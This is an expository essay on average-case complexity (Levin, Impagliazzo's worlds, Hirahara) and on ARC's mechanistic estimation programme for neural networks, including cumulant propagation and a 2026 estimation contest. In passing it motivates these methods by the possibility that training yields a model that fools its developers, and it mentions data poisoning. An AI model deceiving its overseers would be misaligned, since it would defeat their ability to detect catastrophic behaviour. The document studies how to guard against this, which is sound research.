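Hamiltonian path and three-colouring are easy on dense random graphs partly because the answer to each problem is almost always the same. Nearly all of these graphs have a Hamiltonian path, and nearly none can be coloured with three colours. An algorithm that does well on them may be of little use on a graph whose answer is hard to predict.

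### Noise added to the worst case

Smoothed analysis relies less on a convenient distribution than average-case analysis does. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain the success of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming finds the largest value of a linear expression, such as profit, subject to linear constraints, such as limits on materials. The constraints define a solid with flat faces, and the simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the value at each step. It is usually fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a slightly distorted n-dimensional cube on which a common version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners.

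In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks any linear program x, and then Gaussian noise g, scaled by a factor σ, slightly changes its numbers. The smoothed running time is

maxₓ E[t(x + σg)],

the expected time for the adversary's best choice. With σ = 0 this is the worst-case time, and with a very large σ the noise swamps the adversary's choice and leaves an ordinary average. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. Bad linear programs exist, but they are so isolated that an adversary who can't control the last digits will rarely hit one.

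Levin restricts the adversary to distributions that a fast algorithm can compute, while Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis lets the adversary choose any starting instance but then adds random noise to it. The smoothed guarantee is more useful to someone who knows roughly what instances look like but not how likely each one is.

However, the result concerned a problem already known to be tractable, not an NP-complete one. Linear programming has had a worst-case polynomial-time algorithm since 1979, and smoothed analysis explained why a particular method for solving it works well. The noise may also be unrealistic. Many coefficients in real linear programs are exactly zero, for example when a product doesn't use a material, and Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero.

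### Evidence that some problems stay hard

Nobody knows an algorithm that is polynomial on average for any of Levin's complete problems, and most researchers expect that none exists. Much of the evidence comes from cryptography. Users of a cryptosystem pick their keys at random, so nearly every key must resist attack. If such a cryptosystem exists, then some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution. Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem then implies that the complete problems are also hard on average, even with simple distributions.

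This evidence is only as strong as the failed search for attacks behind it. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, warned that confidence in the hardness of factoring rested on researchers having found no good method in twenty years. The warning seems timely after the AI results of autumn 2026. In late November there were rumours that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly. According to Quanta Magazine, the company announced an attack on a little-used encryption algorithm, and the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

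Ben-David and colleagues proved that if every problem in DistNP has an algorithm that is polynomial on average, then deterministic machines can solve in time 2^O(n) every problem that nondeterministic machines can solve in that time. Guessing would then give no real advantage to a machine with exponential time. Most researchers doubt that, so the result is another kind of evidence that some problems in DistNP are hard on average.

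Their proof starts with a problem that a nondeterministic machine solves in exponential time. It treats each n-bit instance as a binary number N and replaces it with a string of N ones. This string can have about 2ⁿ symbols, so a running time exponential in n is polynomial in the new length, and the new problem is in NP. Because the new problem has just one instance of each length, Levin's condition, E[t^ε] = O(N), becomes t = O(N^(1/ε)) for every instance. An algorithm that is polynomial on average for the new problem is therefore polynomial in the worst case, which gives an exponential-time algorithm for the original.

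The theorem doesn't show that P ≠ NP implies hardness on average. If P = NP, the two exponential classes coincide, but nobody has proved the converse, so the assumption that they differ is stronger than P ≠ NP. The instances of the hard problem in the proof are also just strings of ones, so it provides no evidence about whether problems on random graphs or random formulas are hard.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that if DistNP contains any problem hard on average, it contains some that are neither easy nor complete. So if familiar random problems are difficult to prove complete, that is not evidence that they are easy.

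### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds that remained possible given what was known.

| World | NP in the worst case | NP on average | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | no | no |
| Heuristica | hard | easy | no | no |
| Pessiland | hard | hard | no | no |
| Minicrypt | hard | hard | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | hard | hard | yes | yes |

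To compare them, Impagliazzo imagines Professor Grouse trying to humiliate his pupil, the young Gauss, with a problem Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards, so his problem must be in NP. In Algorithmica he has no chance, because Gauss can turn any method of checking answers into a method of finding them. In Minicrypt he succeeds by picking a secret x, computing a one-way function f(x), and asking for any input that gives the same output. In Cryptomania, Grouse and another pupil can agree on a problem by talking in front of the whole class, and both will know the answer but Gauss won't. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, provided that systems such as RSA are secure.

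Heuristica has problems that Gauss can't solve, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. Heuristica seems almost as good as Algorithmica, since the problems that arise in practice presumably aren't the result of a year spent searching for hard ones. Cryptography fails in both worlds, because an eavesdropper willing to spend somewhat more time than the users can break their codes.

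But Impagliazzo points out that in Heuristica, unlike in Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. The second problem therefore takes 3T to reach and 6T to solve, and the third takes 9T to reach and 18T to solve. The solving time triples at each step, so the tenth problem takes nearly 40,000T to solve.

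Circuit design shows the same weakness. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest circuit that computes a given function. In Algorithmica, the engineer can build a fast test of whether a circuit computes the function, then use it to search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Heuristica, the test works on most circuits, but the smallest ones are highly unusual and may take exponential time to find, so the test could fail on exactly those. A method that is good on average can fail when its inputs come from an optimization process, even if nobody is trying to defeat it.

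Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily generate problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Suppose he had a program that turned random bits into a hard problem together with its solution. Because Pessiland has no one-way functions, Gauss could work backwards from the problem to random bits that produce it, run the program on them, and read off a solution. Pessiland's hard problems are therefore useless for cryptography, since legitimate users have no advantage over eavesdroppers. Some forms of quantum cryptography may not need one-way functions, so *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) examines whether quantum cryptography could be impossible in such a world too.

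Pessiland has one advantage for anyone who wants to predict computations. Impagliazzo notes that without one-way functions, and when inputs come from a samplable distribution, a general method can learn in polynomial time on average to predict an unknown algorithm's behaviour from examples of its inputs and outputs. The method doesn't have to examine the algorithm's structure. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, by contrast, pseudorandom functions exist. A short program can compute such a function, but someone who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot efficiently tell it from a random function. Some computations in these worlds are therefore unpredictable, even on average, without access to their code or key.

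### Attempts to rule out Heuristica

To rule out Heuristica, one must prove that if NP is easy on average, it is easy in the worst case. The most direct approach would turn an algorithm that works on most instances into one that works on all of them, by running it on a fixed set of randomly chosen instances. This probably fails. As Goldberg and colleagues recall, Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that if it worked for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lower levels, which few researchers think happens.

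Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved a weaker result. If NP has no fast randomized algorithm in the worst case, then for every fast algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs. But the distribution may depend on the algorithm. Another algorithm, perhaps one given more time, could do well on it, so the result is compatible with Heuristica. It still matters in practice, because a user usually relies on one particular algorithm and an adversary may know which.

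Shuichi Hirahara made the main recent advance by considering the whole polynomial hierarchy, whose problems can alternate between "there is" and "for all". Circuit minimization is an example, since it asks whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the right output for all inputs. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each has a worst-case algorithm that takes time 2^O(n/log n). This is faster than 2^n but still far from polynomial time. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the exponent is n/log₂ n, or about 100, instead of 1,000.

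The contrapositive of Hirahara's theorem is that if some problem in the hierarchy needs more than 2^O(n/log n) time on its worst instances, then some problem in the hierarchy is hard on average. Worst-case assumptions this strong look less safe now that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the refutation doesn't contradict this one, because satisfiability could be easier than expected while other problems in the hierarchy remain that hard.

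The proofs of Hirahara's theorem all use a time-limited version of K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues showed that this is not a coincidence. They consider two problems that both ask whether a string x has a short program that prints it within t steps. In the "standard gap" problem, an algorithm must distinguish such strings only from those that have no similarly short program even when the time limit rises to a polynomial in t, such as t². In the "mild gap" problem, the limit rises only to t plus a polynomial in the length of x, so the two kinds of string are harder to tell apart. The programs may use random bits and may get answers to problems in the hierarchy from an oracle, without computing them.

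Goldberg and colleagues proved that the standard problem is easy in the worst case exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and that the mild problem is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy is therefore equivalent to showing that a fast algorithm for the standard problem yields one for the mild problem. The difference between average-case and worst-case ease corresponds to a difference in how much extra time separates the two kinds of string.

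They also proved that many familiar techniques can't close this gap. A proof "relativizes" if it still works when every algorithm gets access to the same oracle. There is an oracle for which the standard problem is easy and the mild one is hard, so no relativizing proof can exclude Heuristica for the hierarchy. Excluding it for the hierarchy is necessary for excluding it for NP.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the matter either, because it would rule out Algorithmica in its strict form but leave Heuristica possible. Opinions differ on how close such a proof is. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling, for the first time, that it is not far off. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. Even the recent algebraic result on the permanent, proved by Anthropic,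 gives a modest lower bound. Computational Complexity reports it as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which exceeds every polynomial but grows much more slowly than an exponential.

### Distributions that arise in practice

Levin's theory can show that a problem is hard on average for some simple distribution, or transfer an algorithm from one distribution to another that the first dominates. It rarely settles whether the instances someone has are easy. Impagliazzo saw this weakness in older studies of particular algorithms, because the distributions that arise in practice are hard to describe and results for "nice" distributions don't capture how difficult real instances are. Levin's framework covers a whole class of distributions instead. But a theorem that every problem is easy for every distribution in the class would put us in Algorithmica or Heuristica, and a theorem that some problem is hard for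 some distribution may be irrelevant to a particular application.

Fortnow's example of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster in general than trying all groups of 300. The random-graph model gives little guidance because it treats friendships as independent. In reality, two friends of the same person are much more likely than strangers to know each other. A good model would have to include families, schools and workplaces, and an algorithm's average time could change with each of them, as it did for three-colouring when only the number of edges changed.

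Fortnow also notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with satisfiability solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. Their success is evidence about the instances people have tried, but it provides no average-case guarantee for the next instance without a description of where those instances come from.

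## Which average: over inputs, questions, networks or training runs

For a neural network, "good on average" is ambiguous even when the distribution of instances is fully specified. In Levin's theory, only the instance is random, but ARC's setting has up to four sources of randomness: the input x that the network receives, the question c asked about it, the network's parameters θ (its weights), and the seed s (the random bits a training run uses). An estimator can do well on average over one of these and badly over another.

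### What each average permits

The estimator has to predict the average over inputs, so this average hides failures by the network. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice for 1% of requests. The average is the same whether those requests are scattered at random or are all the requests in one language. A perfect estimator returns 0.01 in both cases, so people who write in that language could not learn their own risk from the estimate.

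An average over inputs depends on how the inputs are distributed, and nobody can write down that distribution for real use. Most of ARC's results so far concern random bits or Gaussian noise, but ARC would eventually like to handle something like "plausible inputs for GPT-6". Researchers can't learn how often people ask for homework help by analyzing a network, so they have to count. ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn about the inputs but not about the model, because training may have optimized the model to fool its developers. The input data hasn't been optimized to do that unless someone has poisoned it.

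In ARC's simplest example, x is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown mean. The estimator infers the mean from T samples, then deduces the network's average output. Its squared error is proportional to 1/T, as with sampling, but smaller. If the network only tests whether x is positive, and the true mean is 0, the squared error is about 0.16/T, compared with 0.25/T for running the network on all T samples.

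A question, which ARC calls a "context", is a part of the input that stays fixed while the rest varies. For a chatbot, the context c might be a prompt, and the rest of the input, x, the random bits it uses to compose a reply. The estimator must then predict how often the reply to a given prompt is catastrophic. If its guarantee covers only the average over prompts, the estimator may be completely wrong about a few of them.

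An average over network parameters is weaker still. Trained networks are a tiny share of all possible weight settings, so the estimator could be wrong about every network anyone would want to use with little effect on the average. With an average over training seeds, the estimator has to work for the networks that a training method produces, but the estimator may still fail on an occasional run. Such a failure matters to a developer who trains and releases only one very large model.

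A guarantee can also be worst-case over one part of a network and average-case over another. ARC poses a problem about a network with two layers of weights, in which the estimator must match sampling for every setting of the second layer, but only on average over random settings of the first. This guarantee may not hold if someone chooses the second layer after seeing the first.

### The matching sampling principle

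The first version of ARC's principle averaged only over inputs. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the parameters θ, there is a short explanation π such that, for every tolerance ε > 0, G

1. takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network,
2. has a squared error of at most ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)], where Var_x is the variance of the output over random inputs, and
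3. is mechanistic.

"Short" means at most a constant times as long as θ.

The first two conditions allow the estimator as much time and expected squared error as averaging the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4, so the expected squared error can be at most 0.000025, and the root-mean-square error at most 0.005.

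The order of the clauses matters. The estimator comes before the parameters, so one algorithm has to work for every setting of the weights, even the least favourable. The explanation comes after the parameters, so it can depend on them, but it comes before the tolerance, so the same explanation has to work for both rough and precise estimates.

ARC expects mechanistic estimators to beat sampling easily on highly structured networks. The principle requires only that they match it, because some computations have details that no explanation could shorten. ARC's example is a circuit on 100 bits whose output depends only on the first 10, with no further pattern, and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but it should leave out the 49%, which is an accident, so the estimator has to check the combinations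 itself. If it has time to check only 512, it counts half of the rest as 1s, and its typical error is about 0.011. Sampling with 512 random inputs has a typical error of about 0.022, because it repeats some combinations and extrapolates from those it has checked to the rest.

This version of the principle fails because the explanation can contain the answer. Copying the answer hardly seems mechanistic, but the third condition can't exclude it without a formal definition of "mechanistic".

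ARC repairs the principle by adding a random question that the explanation cannot anticipate. The network now takes two inputs, c and x. Let A(c) be its average output over random x for a fixed c, and V(c) the variance. The estimator receives θ, π, c and ε, and the second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − A(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[V(c)],

where c is a uniformly random string of bits. In words, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has a short explanation, such that at every tolerance the estimator's squared error is no worse than sampling's on average over random questions.

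The repair depends on the explanation being short. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ questions of 100 bits. An explanation of a million bits could list the answers to 50,000 of them at 20 bits each, a negligible share. But if the questions are 10 bits long, there are only 1,024, and the same explanation could list every answer. The principle therefore has little content unless there are far more questions than answers the explanation could list.

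The new bound allows the estimator to be badly wrong about some questions. With outputs of 0 or 1, ε = 0.01 and an average variance of about 1/4, it can be off by the maximum of 1 on one question in 40,000. For 100-bit questions, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. Sampling does not have this weakness, since its expected squared error is ε²V(c) for each question separately. A mechanistic estimator only has to match sampling's average, so it can have all its error on a few questions. (For rare events, even the average bound may be too loose to be useful.)

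### Why ARC does not require accuracy on every question

Sampling works for every question, but ARC doesn't require the same of its own estimators. In ARC's example, c is a program that runs on x and outputs 1 on every input for some subtle reason. Sampling gives the right answer without identifying the reason, but a mechanistic estimator can't generalize from the runs it has seen, so it needs an explanation of the program.

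The explanation π can't provide this, because it depends on θ and not on c. It also couldn't cover every program in advance, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits. The estimator would have to find the structure of an arbitrary program by itself, in the same time that sampling takes to run the program 1/ε² times. Random programs are easier because most of them have no interesting structure.

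Most questions that people care about are neither random nor the worst possible. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, said in 2026 that ARC hopes to handle such questions with a single explanation for each network. A network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of about the same size, which would let the estimator answer typical questions about the network. Someone who picks a very specific question of n bits might have to supply another n bits of advice. The main explanation would develop during training to make sense of the network as a whole, not to answer any particular question. It would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would handle by taking more time.

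A specific question is harder because the error bound applies to the average error over questions. A particular n-bit question has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so its squared error can be up to 2ⁿ times the average. In the example with ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees nothing about any single question once questions are 16 bits long. Using 2ⁿ times as much computing time could restore the guarantee. Christiano's n bits of advice would take far fewer resources, provided that suitable advice exists and someone can find it.

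Levin's domination condition covers cases between the uniform average and the worst case. If people send no prompt more than K times as often as it would appear under the uniform distribution, the mean squared error is at most K times the bound for that distribution. A developer who can argue that K is about 10 gets a bound only about 10 times weaker. But an attacker who searches for the worst prompt can make K as large as the number of possible prompts.

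### Finding the explanation during training

The principle so far states only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC has a second version, "train and explain", to address this. For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters, there must be an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The bound then applies to the error averaged over both c and s.

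ARC pictures E running alongside T and adding to the explanation as training adds structure to the network. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The original version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing time, so T can search for the worst parameters and E for the most helpful explanation.

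E receives the seed so that it can follow the whole training run, because the finished weights may not reveal enough. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so well that no fast algorithm can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case.

An average over both questions and seeds doesn't determine how the errors are distributed. In the example with ε = 0.01, an estimator satisfies the bound if it is completely wrong about one question in 40,000 after every training run. It also satisfies the bound if it is right about every question except after one run in 40,000, when it is wrong about all of them. That run could be the one that produced a dangerous model.

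ARC also does not require the estimator to check that its explanation is true. Suppose T tries many settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can observe this and record it in π, but has no short argument that would prove it to the estimator. The average can be very far from its expected value. If θ has 1,000 bits and each setting gives an entirely random function, the most extreme average among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions is about 37 standard deviations away.

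An estimator that relied only on the function being random would need about |θ| times as long to match sampling, where |θ| is the length of the parameters. ARC doubts this is feasible for a network with a trillion parameters. It prefers to have the estimator treat the explanation as true, because the bound already guarantees accuracy on average over training. This is reasonable as long as the explanation comes from E, but the estimator has no protection against a false explanation from another source.

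### Random instances, which need no explanation

A third version of the principle leaves θ empty and puts the whole problem in the random question c. The estimator then gets no explanation, because a random instance has no special structure for an explanation to describe. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several such problems. In one of them, c is a list of k random directions in n-dimensional space, and the estimator must estimate the probability that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them.

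In another problem, c is a random formula of k clauses with three variables each, and the estimator predicts the share of assignments that satisfy it. Exactly counting the satisfying assignments of every such formula is as hard as any problem in #P. This version avoids that difficulty because the answer can be approximate and the estimator can do badly on unusual formulas.

Random networks fit the same pattern if their weights take the place of c. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. A result for random weights therefore doesn't by itself guarantee anything about any trained network.

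In the version for random programs, c is a program and the estimator must predict its average output without advice. A crude estimate is good enough for most random programs, but the bound must hold at every tolerance ε. Each n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the estimator must be accurate for every one of them once ε is much smaller than 2^(−n/2). ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure. Similarly, an errorless scheme in Levin's theory must answer every instance once its permitted failure rate is small enough.

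### Comparison with Levin's theory

The following comparison with Levin is not ARC's, since ARC doesn't mention him when stating the principle. It uses the version of the principle in which questions are random and every setting of the parameters has an explanation.

| | Levin's theory | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A string, with a yes-or-no question about it | A question c about a given network |
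| Distribution | Any distribution over strings that a fast algorithm can compute | Uniformly random bits for c |
| Permitted failure | Very long running times on rare instances | Large errors on rare questions |
| Advice | None | One short explanation for each network, which can't depend on c |
| Correct answer | Exactly yes or no | A number, with a mean squared error no worse than sampling's |

An algorithm that is polynomial on average in Levin's sense always gives the correct answer but may take a long time on some instances, and a user who stops waiting at least knows that the instance is hard. ARC's estimator finishes on time but, like an algorithm that is allowed to err, may be wrong without warning. The principle does not require it to report how uncertain it is about a particular question.

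ARC's principle uses a uniform distribution, but it covers every samplable distribution of questions, the wider class that Ben-David and colleagues proposed. This is because the principle applies to every architecture, so M can begin by using any fast procedure to turn the random bits of c into a more realistic question. ARC's estimator has an advantage over an algorithm in the setting of Ben-David and colleagues, because it sees the random bits as well as the question they produce. Professor Grouse, in Impagliazzo's story, could not use a one-way function to stump a pupil who saw the random bits behind each problem.

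Both theories have a hardest case based on a machine that can run any program. In Levin's theory, it is bounded halting. ARC shows that an estimator for a universal Turing machine, a simple model of such a machine, would provide estimators for every architecture. ARC's proof is easier than Levin's because the parameters θ are not random. The proof rewrites θ as a slightly longer program and leaves c and x unchanged, so the probabilities of c and x stay the same and there is no need to prove domination.

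Both also involve compression. Levin's completeness proof compresses likely strings so that random bits have a good chance of producing them. ARC hopes to turn worst-case networks into average-case ones in a similar way, by describing an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution. In Levin's case, the distribution is given as part of the problem and a fast algorithm computes the code, but for a trained network, someone has to find the distribution first. ARC concedes that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

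The comparison fails because every term in Levin's theory has an exact definition, but ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". The principle depends on this term because, without the third condition, ordinary sampling satisfies the other two with an empty explanation, on average over its own random draws.

ARC gives an example of a mechanistic estimator that samples at random, contrary to the rule of thumb that such estimators don't. The task is to estimate the average, over the numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. A sampling algorithm evaluates the function at m random numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator can compute the same sum from the same random numbers, but it must divide by 2³⁰, which keeps its default guess of zero for every number it hasn't checked. Because the two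 algorithms differ only in this division, a formal definition of a mechanistic estimator would have to capture the reasoning that makes dividing by 2³⁰ acceptable but not dividing by m.

ARC considers its researchers' sense of "mechanistic" clear enough to guide their work. They can prove that a particular estimator matches sampling on a particular architecture, as Wu and colleagues did for wide random networks. But nobody can yet prove the principle false. Sampling meets the first two conditions, so a disproof would have to show that no mechanistic algorithm does, and that requires knowing which algorithms count as mechanistic.

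ARC's leaders nevertheless hold a stronger view. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano conjectures that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with computing time than the best empirical method, whether or not that method is simple sampling. He also calls ARC's bet falsifiable and thinks that if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Until someone defines "mechanistic", evidence against the bet would have to come from repeated failures to explain particular networks.

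## Random networks, trained networks and the problem of structure

ARC's best results so far are for random networks. The estimator receives the weights of a network and predicts its average output on Gaussian inputs, but its error only has to be small on average over random choices of the weights. Christiano and colleagues described a suitable algorithm, cumulant propagation, in 2022, and Wu and colleagues refined it until it beat sampling on wide networks. But deployed networks are trained, and training can change the weights in ways that make the algorithm fail.

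### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. For the neurons in one layer, the first-order cumulants are the means of their activations, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how neurons vary together in threes, and so on. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant of third or higher order is zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

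The algorithm computes the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order K, and returns the means it finds at the output, without running the network on an input. It starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. All other input cumulants are 0.

Multiplying by the weights is an exact step. If neuron i receives the sum Zᵢ = Σₐ WᵢₐXₐ, then

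Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Σₐ Σᵦ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Cov(Xₐ, Xᵦ),

and higher-order cumulants follow the same rule, with one more weight for each extra neuron. Wu and colleagues use random weights with variance 2/n, where n is the width of the network. This is the standard choice for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With n = 256, each neuron in the first layer has a variance of about 2 before ReLU, and the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 2/√256 = 0.125 in size.

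The approximation comes in at the activation function. When two neurons are jointly Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the covariance after ReLU is an infinite sum,

Cov(ReLU(Zᵢ), ReLU(Zⱼ)) = Σₖ aₖ² Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The numbers aₖ come from a Hermite expansion, a way of writing a function as a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. In the example, a₁ = 1/2 and a₂ is about 0.28, so the first term is about 0.031 and the second about 0.0006. Stopping after the first term loses about 2% of the covariance, and the loss shrinks as the network gets wider.

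The same shortcut fails for the variance of a single neuron. Setting i = j in the formula replaces 0.125 with 2, which doesn't shrink with width. The first term then gives 0.5, but the true variance is 0.68. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When K is odd, they also track one extra number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. Without these two adjustments, the algorithm's error stopped shrinking with width.

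ReLU makes the activations non-negative, so they are no longer Gaussian and third-order and higher cumulants appear. The next set of weights adds up many of these activations, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian. Higher orders therefore matter less in a wide network, so the algorithm can drop everything above order K. This leaves a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. At width 256, ignoring constants, K = 1 is as accurate as 256 samples, K = 2 as about 65,000, and K = 3 as about 17 million.

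Higher orders take a lot of computation, because a full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries. Wu and colleagues found that for K ≥ 3 they can store the order-K table in a factorized form with only about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers and keep this form through every layer, which gives the same answer about n times faster.

### The theorem and the measured gain

The main theorem holds the number of hidden layers fixed and lets the width n grow. It assumes Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian weights and polynomial activation functions. Like sampling, the basic version of cumulant propagation achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), where ε is the tolerance. The factorized version takes time O(n/ε²), which is n times faster, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In both cases, ε can shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

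The theorem treats depth as a constant, but the algorithm gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers, the mean squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. The ratio of depth to width would then determine how much each extra order helps.

The experiments use ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, and take the correct answers from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less error. With eight, they were less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

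These comparisons count operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, which Hilton attributes to nobody having seriously tried to optimize them for hardware. That seems fixable, but the difficulty with deep networks may not be. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones as the tolerance goes to zero.

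### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC's other results on random instances concern averages of a product of k random factors. The problems about random directions (the half-space problem) and random formulas both have this form, because each direction or clause contributes a factor that is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

ARC's algorithm multiplies in the factors one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the product so far with its best approximation by a polynomial of low degree d, where d is the largest integer with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with as much time as 10,000 samples would take, d is 2. Finally, the algorithm computes the average of the last polynomial exactly. Cumulant propagation also alternates between advancing the computation and simplifying the result.

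The choice of which parts of the current product to keep at each step depends on the remaining factors. The Alignment Research Center knows the distribution of those factors, so its algorithm can keep the parts that are most likely to affect the final average. This is sensible for typical factors, but someone could choose the remaining factors by hand so that the final average depends on exactly the parts the algorithm discarded.

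For half-spaces and random formulas with three variables per clause, ARC's methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. One of the methods for formulas comes closer to handling the worst case. It expands each factor in a standard set of basis functions and allows coefficients of any size, as long as their signs are random.

Permanents show how much the result depends on the distribution. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. If the entries are randomly +1 or −1, the products are uncorrelated, and their average is so close to zero that always answering "zero" has a mean squared error of only 1/n!. Sampling would need about 3.6 million products to match that error for a 10 × 10 matrix, so ARC calls this case trivial. If the entries are 0 or 1, the products are never negative and many are correlated, and ARC's algorithm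 still does worse than sampling.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these algorithms. Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average activation of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd scores each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, subject to a minimum share. The rules allow any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

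Contrary to that expectation, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The shape of the networks explains much of sampling's success. Their ratio of depth to width was 1/8, compared with 1/64 in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues beat sampling.

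In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) used language models to help survey the methods that entrants published. The record is selective because most high-scoring entrants published nothing. An earlier version of the survey reports that the gain from adding third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. At depth 32, the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One team traced the shrinking gain to errors in the means, which pass from each layer to the next at almost full strength and build up over all 32 layers.

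Team Puffi improved cumulant propagation at this depth by tracking at most four patterns of variation instead of the full table of fourth-order cumulants. The method's error was 77% lower than that of the third-order method of Wu and colleagues, but still about eight times that of a good sampling scheme on the same networks. The team had more success using a cumulant calculation for the first part of the network to correct a sampled average, which reduced the sampling scheme's error by about 18%.

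Jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at the same small budget to find the depth at which sampling becomes more accurate. This happened at a depth below 24 for networks 64 neurons wide, but not until a depth of at least 48 for networks 1,024 wide. The Phase 1 networks were close to the point where the two methods perform equally well. However, this test allowed only 512 samples at width 256. A contestant could use over 100 times as many, which would reduce sampling error but not the error of an analytic method with a fixed maximum order.

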